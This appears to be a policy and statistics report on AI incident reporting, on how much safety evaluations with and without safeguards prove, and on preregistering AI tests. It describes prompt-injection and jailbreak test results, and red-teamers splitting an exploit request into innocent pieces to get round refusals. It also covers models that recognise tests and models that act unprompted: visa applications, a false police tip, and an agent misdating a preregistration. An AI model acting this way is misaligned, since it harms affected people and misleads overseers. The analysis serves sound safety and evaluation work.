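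In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they must report security incidents involving their models. It did so after the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force named no penalties for companies that fail to report. The task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Its 120-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027.

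The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that get around its operator's controls. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, although the government processed none of them and nobody was hurt. The guidance also invites companies to share near misses with the agencies. If they do, the government will know far more than it does now, but it designed the system to warn officials rather than inform the public.

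A bill introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 would set stricter rules, requiring developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), on the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce and could face fines of up to $2 million. The department would have to pass the most dangerous cases on to Congress within 48 hours.

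### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Companies have good reason to fear an honest incident report, because it may state what failed, who knew and when, which is what someone suing the company would want. McGregor points out that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Doctors have the same worry. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

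McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The same is true of an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use it.

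Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could help a company in a lawsuit, because the company could use its participation to show the court that it had acted responsibly. Her argument is strongest for companies that fixed what they reported. If a company reported the same fault five times and did nothing, its reports would be evidence against it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that broad reporting requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information.

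Accascina proposes keeping the reports confidential and making the lessons public. NASA does this with a bulletin that any pilot can read. Lessons help other developers avoid the same mistake, but someone who wants to know whether a safety measure worked needs totals as well. A government could publish totals without revealing who made each report or what went wrong. For example, it could say that chatbot companies had reported 340 cases in which a user was seriously injured, and state how many conversations the companies had hosted.

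When few companies report and California's summary lists only one critical incident for 2026, people may be able to guess whose it was. And if the public judges companies by their totals, the company that searches hardest for incidents will look the worst, so someone also has to check how companies search. Anthropic discovered in late September 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. A total for July published at the start of September would have missed the tip, and Anthropic's record would have looked better if it had never searched.

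The public should accept confidentiality for accounts of what went wrong, because many would never exist without it. It has much less reason to accept confidentiality for the total number of incidents or for how much AI systems are used.

### What would make a fall believable

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question template: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a certain group exposed to a certain risk? For a chatbot, the question might be how many people were injured each month after conversations about self-harm, per million such conversations. Answering it, and treating a fall in the rate as success, requires at least the following.

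| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| For each incident: when it happened, when someone discovered it and when they reported it | Recent months always look safer until late reports arrive |
| The AI system, its version and the safeguards switched on | Otherwise nobody can connect a fall to a safeguard |
| The type of harm, its severity on a fixed scale and the number of people harmed | One entry may mean one injury or a thousand |
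| Who discovered it, and a reference number shared between databases | This reveals changes in how hard people are looking, and prevents double counting |
| For each month: the amount of relevant use, divided by version and country | A rate needs the right denominator |
| An estimate of the share of harms reported, with a range | A fall in reports may be only a fall in reporting |

The first four rows describe the incidents. A company or regulator could publish totals for each category while keeping the details confidential. Only the companies can supply the fifth row, the amount of use.

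The share reported is the hardest to estimate, but one way to do it is to compare two sources. Suppose hospitals record 100 injuries linked to a chatbot, the company records 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The company found 40 of the hospitals' 100 cases, which suggests it finds about 40% of all cases. Its 80 cases would then be 40% of a total of about 200. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a bad pair because both draw their cases from the news, so their lists would overlap heavily even if journalists had missed almost all incidents.

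Even a wide estimate of the share of harms that get reported can be enough to show that the rate of harm fell. In the earlier example, recorded incidents rose from 100 to 160 while conversations doubled from 10 million to 20 million. If 10% of harms were reported in the first year, there were 100 harms per million conversations. If the second year's share was somewhere between 10% and 40%, there were between 20 and 80 harms per million, so the rate fell even though the recorded total rose. But if the first year's share could have been anywhere from 5% to 20%, that year's rate was between 50 and 200 per million. The two ranges then overlap, and nobody could be sure that the chatbot had become safer.

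## How much a clean safety evaluation proves

A developer can test whether a safeguard works without waiting for someone to get hurt. It can send its model the kinds of request that lead to harm, once with the safeguard off and once with it on, and count the failures each time. The run without the safeguard provides the comparison that incident databases lack. If both runs use the same model and the same requests, little except the safeguard can explain a large difference in failures.

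Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI system will read while doing a task for someone else. Anthropic built 110 browsing scenarios containing such attacks and ran each one ten times. Of the 1,100 attacks, 29 succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection off, and none succeeded with them on.

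### Publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish test results both with and without safeguards. They noted that the test without safeguards shows what could happen if someone got round them or stole the model. When they wrote in 2025, few companies were publishing both. OpenAI had done so for its model o1. Anthropic had published results only for "low-refusal" versions of its models, and Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. Meta had offered a single vague sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

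Some developers now do better. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first filters of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, from 86% to 4.4%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how the model refused far more harmful requests once its instructions included a refusal policy. The card for Fable 5.1 has several pairs:

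| Test of Fable 5.1 | Safeguard tested | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in seven languages | Anthropic's standing instructions to its chatbot | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Prompt injection while browsing | Filters on what the model reads and does | 2.64% | 0% |
| Prompt injection while coding, strongest attacker | Filter on what the model reads | 56.87% | 12.80% |
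| Prompt injection while operating a computer | Filter on what the model reads | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The coding result depends heavily on what the developer counts. The filter cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios without the filter and 36 with it. The filter would therefore stop most one-off attacks but would rarely stop someone who could keep trying.

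The result also depends on which safeguards are off. Fable 5.1 has another filter, meant to stop people using it for hacking, that sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That filter stayed on during the coding test and sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a reply from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The filter may therefore have made the system more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, or it may have picked out the most dangerous attacks, which could have succeeded against Fable 5.1 too. Repeating the test with the hacking filter off would help show which explanation is right.

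Many recent results still cover only the model without its usual safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI ran its main safety and jailbreak tests without the filters that normally surround the model. OpenAI did test some conversations about self-harm and violence with an extra safeguard that carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also ran many of its tests, including those on mental health, without its full production safeguards. Testing the model alone is sensible because developers want it to behave well even if a filter fails, but outsiders can't tell from these results how much protection the filters add.

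### What zero failures can rule out

If each test has a probability p of producing harm, and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests produce none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass 299 independent tests with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A clean result therefore rules out a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. That confidence level is based on how often such a model would pass. It is not the probability that the tested model's rate is below 1%, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

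There is a shortcut for other numbers of tests. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983, puts the highest harm rate still compatible with 520 clean tests at about 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%.

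The rule gives a limit of 0.27% for Anthropic's 1,100 clean browsing attempts. That is too optimistic, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. With the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, in only 10 scenarios. Independent successes would have been spread over about 26, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. At worst, the ten attempts at each scenario count as one, which leaves 110 independent trials and a limit of 2.7% of scenarios.

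To account for repetition, statisticians can divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between tests in the same group. The result estimates how many independent tests would provide the same amount of information. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,100 tests provide about as much information as 580 independent ones.

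Some published results don't include the number of harmful replies, which is needed to estimate how often users would receive one. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic used 328 prompts and collected five replies to each. Four prompts (1.2%) led to harmful replies, but Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five replies was harmful, the number of harmful replies could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

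The browsing test is much better evidence that the safeguards helped than that no risk remains. Ten scenarios had at least one successful attack without the safeguards and none with them, and no scenario changed in the other direction. If the safeguards made no difference, all ten changes would favor them only about once in a thousand tries, the same chance as ten coin flips all landing heads. But the result is also consistent with attacks succeeding in one out of 40 similar scenarios.

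### When a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit on the harm rate. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding whether a new version is safer, needs to know how strongly the result favours one possibility over the other. Kaur compares a worse model that produces harm at rate p with a better one that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio for n clean tests is

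[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so the clean result in the earlier chatbot example lowered even odds only to 44%. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the ratio for the same number of prompts is 0.07, and a clean result lowers even odds to 7%. The table shows how quickly the number of prompts needed grows as harm becomes rarer.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds that a model is the worse one | Clean prompts needed to cut those odds to a tenth |
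|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a single result can shift the odds on a given testing budget. If a developer can afford 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the worse model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, the worse model would pass the whole test 25% of the time and the better one 50% of the time. Nobody knows whether harms such as help with biological weapons are that rare. If they are, the developer needs other kinds of evidence, because a somewhat larger test of the same kind would still show very little.

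The amount of evidence a regulator needs before approving a model depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose the regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should then approve the release only if testing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one fails half as often, that takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model fails on only 1 prompt in 10,000, and the safe one again half as often, it takes 92,097.

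When harm is common, a clean result is strong evidence, but even a good model is unlikely to get one. The better model in the 1-in-100 comparison still fails 1 time in 200, so it would pass all 520 prompts only about 7% of the time. Developers of good models should therefore expect some failures, but a few failures can still be reassuring. Exactly one failure in 520 prompts is about seven times as likely from the better model as from the worse one, which would fail about five times on average.

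A single failure matters much more when the question is whether a model can do something at all. If a tester gets a working weapon design from a model and others can repeat the result, the model can produce one, no matter how many other tests come back clean.

Comparing two failure rates also takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts in each, the chance is only 23%. A few dozen prompts would be enough to detect a much larger fall, from 86% to 4.4%. Paired results are therefore most convincing when the unprotected model often fails on the prompts.

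### Better tests instead of bigger ones

A test is informative to the extent that safe and unsafe models get different results on it. Suppose a team of experts attacks a model for a week, using a method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,400 replies, all of them harmless.

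If the experts' method succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, an attack would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Five failed attacks in a row would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure by the better method. Kaur objects to judging a testing method by how often its attacks succeed, because an attack that defeats almost every model can't separate safe models from unsafe ones.

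To find out how well a test distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, a developer has to try it on a model known to be unsafe. Publishing results with and without safeguards also helps, because the results without them show whether the test can detect a failure. In Anthropic's browsing test, 29 attacks succeeded without safeguards, so the later result of zero is evidence that the safeguards worked. In the computer-use test, only 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded with the filter off, and 2 succeeded with it on. That test can show that the model is hard to attack, but so few attacks succeeded without the filter that the test had almost no chance of showing whether the filter helps.

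Expert testing also makes it easy to miscount the trials. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, that counts as one attack, not a hundred independent tests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws, and sent more than 6,500 requests. For 6,500 clean requests, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the failure rate, but only if each request were a separate attack. The testers sometimes spread one attack over several requests.

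The team's results also depend on what counts as a failure. Anthropic reports that the testers obtained no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, they split the work into innocent-looking pieces and got a complete attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. Giving them the same tasks would test whether they can.

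### Test prompts and real use

All these calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If real requests are different, a clean result gives no upper bound on the harm they cause unless someone can show how they relate to the test prompts.

The prompts in safety tests often differ from what people actually ask chatbots. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, prompts from the test sets scored about 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real questions. The test sets may still be good, since they are meant to imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But there is no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can check how well the test prompts imitate them.

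The mismatch between test prompts and real use can make a model look less safe than it is, as with OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. It can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model may refuse a familiar request but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

A safety result can also change when attackers improve. In Anthropic's coding test, the security company Gray Swan first used an attacking program that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. It then trained a stronger version, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first program but less safe against the second. Anthropic considers the second program much more powerful than a realistic attacker, partly because it trained on the test scenarios. Even so, a reader who saw only the 2.68% figure could not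 have known how much it depended on the attacker.

Scores can shift even when nobody is attacking the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preregistered study first published in March 2026, gave six leading models the same questions in four set-ups and scored 60,112 replies. The questions tested whether the models showed bias, answered accurately, agreed with users just to please them, and refused the right requests. In the simplest set-up, the model answered directly. In the other three, it could work in steps with simple tools, revise its answer after criticism from a second copy of itself, or split the question into parts and combine the answers.

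Working in steps and revising after criticism each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin chosen in advance as too small to matter. Splitting the question lowered it by 7.3 points, but much of that drop may have come from the test itself, because most of the questions were multiple choice and splitting them usually removed the answer choices before the model worked on the parts.

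The gap of about 5 to 20 points between formats comes from a follow-up experiment in which models answered the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. It was largest on questions about pleasing the user, where models scored 19.6 points higher when they answered in their own words. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show that the models themselves became safer.

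The averages hid large differences between models. When the set-up split those questions into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. No general correction can convert a score from one set-up to another, so developers have to test the system that people will use. The study didn't cover catastrophic risks, and Opus 4.6 helped to build the software that tested it, so another team should repeat the work. But if tests for fairly well understood properties such as bias are this sensitive to the set-up, there is little reason to assume that tests for rarer and more serious harms are not.

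### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real. Either way, the test would no longer show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent measurement of this ability. The researchers collected 413 records of safety and capability tests and 333 records of real use, then asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors, and all three companies have released more capable models since, so the best score today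 is probably higher.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, and they don't show whether models act on the answer. There is some reason to think they do, since Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

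A model's replies don't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect, and found that this activity differed between tests and real conversations in all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies in a test of honesty contained no sign that it had noticed the test. Anthropic also found internal signs that Fable 5.1 sometimes recognised tests without saying so, but little evidence that the model deliberately underperformed.

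A large test can prove much less if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 prompts but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300 prompts are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its harm rate is 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every prompt, the test shows only that it behaves well during tests.

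### What a system card could say

Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, judged that the science of testing was too young to certify any system as safe. It wrote that in its first year, but nothing since has made a clean result enough to support the sentence "this model is safe". Kaur is right, though, that calling such results worthless goes too far. Narrower claims are available, and a developer could word them like this:

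| Evidence | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| No harmful replies to 520 independent prompts | "We saw no harmful replies to 520 prompts. On prompts like these, this rules out a harm rate above 0.6% at 95% confidence." |
| The browsing test, with and without safeguards | "Attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without our safeguards and in none with them. Up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable." |
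| Five failed attacks by separate expert teams | "Five teams failed to obtain this information. The same method succeeded in nine of ten attempts on a version without safeguards." |
| No harmful replies to 100,000 prompts about a very rare harm | "This rules out a harm rate above 3 in 100,000 on such prompts. It cannot show that the rate is lower than that, and we rely on other evidence." |

Each statement should also specify the model version, the active safeguards and the test set-up, and give the developer's best estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested. None of these statements supports a claim such as "our filter prevents 90% of harm", which would require measurements from real use.

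Developers already have most of the numbers they need to write such sentences. But in the nine public documents about leading models that Kaur reviewed, only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests, and none included the information needed to judge whether the tests were independent.

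## Registering AI evaluations in advance, as clinical trials are

A developer can report a test accurately and still mislead people by leaving out the tests that went badly. Drug companies did this for decades, publishing trials in which a drug had worked while keeping many of the others in company files. Medicine responded with public trial registries, where researchers describe a trial before they know its results, so that others can notice if it disappears or changes. A few AI researchers have begun to do the same with their tests.

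### The trials that doctors never saw

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency sees results that never reach a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) checked whether 74 trials of 12 antidepressants reviewed by the FDA had been published in medical journals.

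| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that 38 of all 74 trials, or 51%, showed this. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The drugs still beat placebos overall, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could measure the exaggeration only because the FDA had a fuller record, and no public body has a comparable record of AI companies' safety tests.

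The 11 trials that were presented as successes only when published show that researchers can mislead without hiding a trial. They can also switch outcomes, choosing what to emphasise after seeing the data. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of milnacipran, a drug for the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. The published article said that both doses significantly improved pain and other symptoms. The FDA's reviewers found no significant effect on pain by itself, and attributed the good result to patients' ratings of how they felt overall.

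### What a registry entry contains

Congress ordered a public registry of clinical trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. At first the law covered few trials. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that, from 2005, their journals would publish only registered trials. According to Zou and colleagues, registrations rose after this, but journals followed the policy voluntarily and still published some unregistered trials.

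A 2007 law went much further. It required researchers to register most American trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase of testing, and to post their results on the same website. Those who break the rules can be fined up to $10,000 a day and can lose federal research funding.

A registry entry lists who is paying for the trial, who can take part, what treatment each group will receive and how many people the researchers want to recruit. The most important part is the main outcome and how and when the researchers will measure it. For a blood pressure drug, that might be the average change in pressure after 12 weeks. If the published article reports the change after six weeks instead, anyone can see the difference. Researchers can revise an entry, but the registry keeps the old versions.

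### Did registration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment improved the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

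In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57% that did before 2000. A trial that measures many things can easily find an improvement by chance, just as a company that tracks ten kinds of harmful reply may see one of them fall by chance.

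This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing their outcomes late, but it doesn't prove it. Only the trials from after 2000 were registered, and all of them were, so there are no unregistered trials from the same period for comparison. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help. Trials counted as registered if they were registered before publication. The institute had begun funding 18 of the 25 later trials before the registry existed, so many of the researchers had probably chosen their main outcome years before they registered it.

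Later trials may also have measured outcomes that are harder to improve, but a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables suggests that this explains little of the change. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or other serious events. Yet among the trials that counted such events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin also found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so the later comparisons were no tougher in that respect.

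There is better evidence that the 2007 law made more results public. Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015), in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*, looked at trials of five widely used antibody drugs that finished between 2008 and 2012. Researchers had posted results for 70% of the trials that the law covered (40 of 57) and 36% of those it didn't (31 of 87). The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as where the trials took place, but they all finished in the same few years, so a general change in attitudes can't easily explain the gap.

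Zou and colleagues found a similar improvement among 142 trials that supported the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the law, researchers had posted results for 10% of the trials, and positive trials were about 1.5 times as likely as others to be published in a journal. Researchers posted and published the results of all 41 trials that the law covered. Misleading articles also became less common. Before the law, positive trials were 2.5 times as likely as others to be published without a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, they were 1.2 times as likely, a difference that could have been due to chance.

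The standard of comparison in that study was the FDA's own interpretation of each trial, which companies could not edit. But the study covered only FDA-approved drugs, and companies had good reason to follow the rules for those because the agency was about to examine them closely. The study can't show what happened to trials of drugs that companies abandoned.

### Late results and altered outcomes

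Outside new drug approvals, compliance has been much less consistent. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Researchers had posted results within the one-year deadline for 41% of these trials, and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%.

The situation has improved since then, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). Robert Califf led the FDA until January 2025. He and his colleagues write that companies get better every year and that universities are improving but still lag behind. When the FDA suspects a violation, it sends a preliminary notice, and it may send a formal one if nothing happens. Califf and colleagues call this very effective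 for the trials that receive notices. But even if every notice works, most violations could go uncorrected if the agency sends few of them.

ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 500,000 studies, but the FDA's preliminary analysis also found that the law's reporting rules seem to apply to fewer than 15% of those that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

Researchers still report outcomes that differ from the ones they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans the researchers had filed beforehand. On average, an article correctly reported 76% of its planned main outcomes and added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre's team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. A registry makes these changes detectable, but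 someone still has to compare each article with its plan, and editors have to be willing to publish corrections.

A trial's registry entry and its journal article can even report different numbers. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020), Talebi, Redberg and Ross compared the posted results of 94 late-stage trials with the journal articles. They found at least one mismatch, or one item they could not compare, in 74% of the trials. Many of the mismatches were small, such as a slightly different average age, and only one trial named a different main outcome in the two places. But 19 trials gave different results for the same main outcome, and readers could not tell which version was right.

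### Why cheap tests need registering more

A developer can run an AI test fifty times in an afternoon and keep the best result, which a drug company can't do with a large trial that costs millions of dollars and takes years. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much results can vary with the setup of an experiment. Vaccaro tested whether language models, like people, let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The experiment was run in 2,430 defensible ways, combining nine models with different instructions, questions, starting numbers and rules for discarding odd answers. Some combinations showed a stronger effect than people typically show, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

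Some economists have argued that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. This makes sense if readers will rerun it themselves. But few people rerun safety tests, and outsiders often can't, because they don't have the prompts or access to the model without its safeguards. Publishing the code helps people repeat the test that a developer chose to report, but it doesn't show how many others the developer tried.

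In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that the largest developers explain very little in their system cards about why they include some tests and not others, or whether they ran tests they left out. Most developers justify their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity. Any omitted tests may all have gone well, but readers of medical journals could once have assumed the same about unpublished antidepressant trials, and they would have been wrong.

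It is hard to know how often anyone registers an AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks, with a field for a link to a registered plan. The field was empty for every benchmark. Some plans may exist but be missing from the collection, because the databases that supply it don't appear to ask for such a link. The field is also part of each benchmark's description, where a plan for testing one model on one date doesn't fit naturally.

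The collection shows that few results get an independent check. For 98% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported one, the developers had filled in none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders had filled in 17% of them.

### Protocols for AI

PREP-Eval is the fullest attempt to bring registration to AI testing. Its authors include researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Stanford and the European Commission's AI Office. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the work, collecting data, analysing them and drawing conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data, the team files its plan in a repository that records the date. The team may depart from the plan, but it must explain every departure in a final report, which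 it adds at the end of the sixth phase.

Two features limit PREP-Eval's value to the public. The team can keep its plan private or show it only to selected people, in which case outsiders gain nothing unless someone they trust has read it. Carro and colleagues also say the protocol suits neither very short deadlines nor well-established routine tests. Exempting routine tests is too generous, because a test that a developer runs on every release is one of the easiest to register, and its results are the ones people will compare over time.

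Vaccaro's template is for experiments on how AI agents behave, but most of it would work for safety tests. Researchers must give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and garbled replies. If another model will grade the answers, they must also name that model and set its instructions in advance. The most useful requirement is a history of pilot tests. A researcher who tried 15 versions of a prompt before registering the last one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the earlier versions, since the researcher may have chosen the last one because it happened to give the desired answer.

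A third proposal, STREAM, is a standard for developers reporting tests of whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It mainly covers what developers should report after a test, such as their methods and results. Carro and colleagues note that STREAM also recommends registration, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said it already registers plans because doing so speeds up its work without lowering quality. They add that none of these sources explains in much detail how to register an evaluation.

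Some recent AI papers show what registration looks like in practice. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, fixed its tasks, stopping rules and statistical analysis before the first run, and its software would not run if anyone had altered the files. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested its own model against criteria registered in advance, and listed each departure from the plan and its effect on the results. Developers of leading chatbots could easily do the same.

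Two other papers show weak points in registration. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) had a registered plan and 147 logged amendments to it. The researchers deserve credit for logging them, but few readers will check 147 changes, and a plan that changes so often constrains the researchers less. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that an AI agent designed and ran under a person's direction. The registration for one analysis was dated the day after the agent computed the result, but the document claimed that the registration came first. The paper admits this and withdraws the document. A registry run by someone else would have made it much harder to misstate the timing, though it still could not have shown whether the agent had already looked at the result.

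### Testing on the next model

Registration protects a drug trial because the patients have not yet taken the drug. If an AI model is already on sale, however, a developer can run the test first and register it afterwards. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) proposed in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers settle the procedure using current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model to come out.

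The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 reviews of scientific papers were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the correct number was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and said which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer. The researchers set up each task in 11 ways, some with leading instructions. They counted a false result whenever a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

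When the researchers repeated the same set-up on the next model, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also registered their own study in March 2026. Six of the seven false results from the model released just before registration disappeared on the first model released afterward. Someone who registered a study on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model from one of the four companies the researchers followed.

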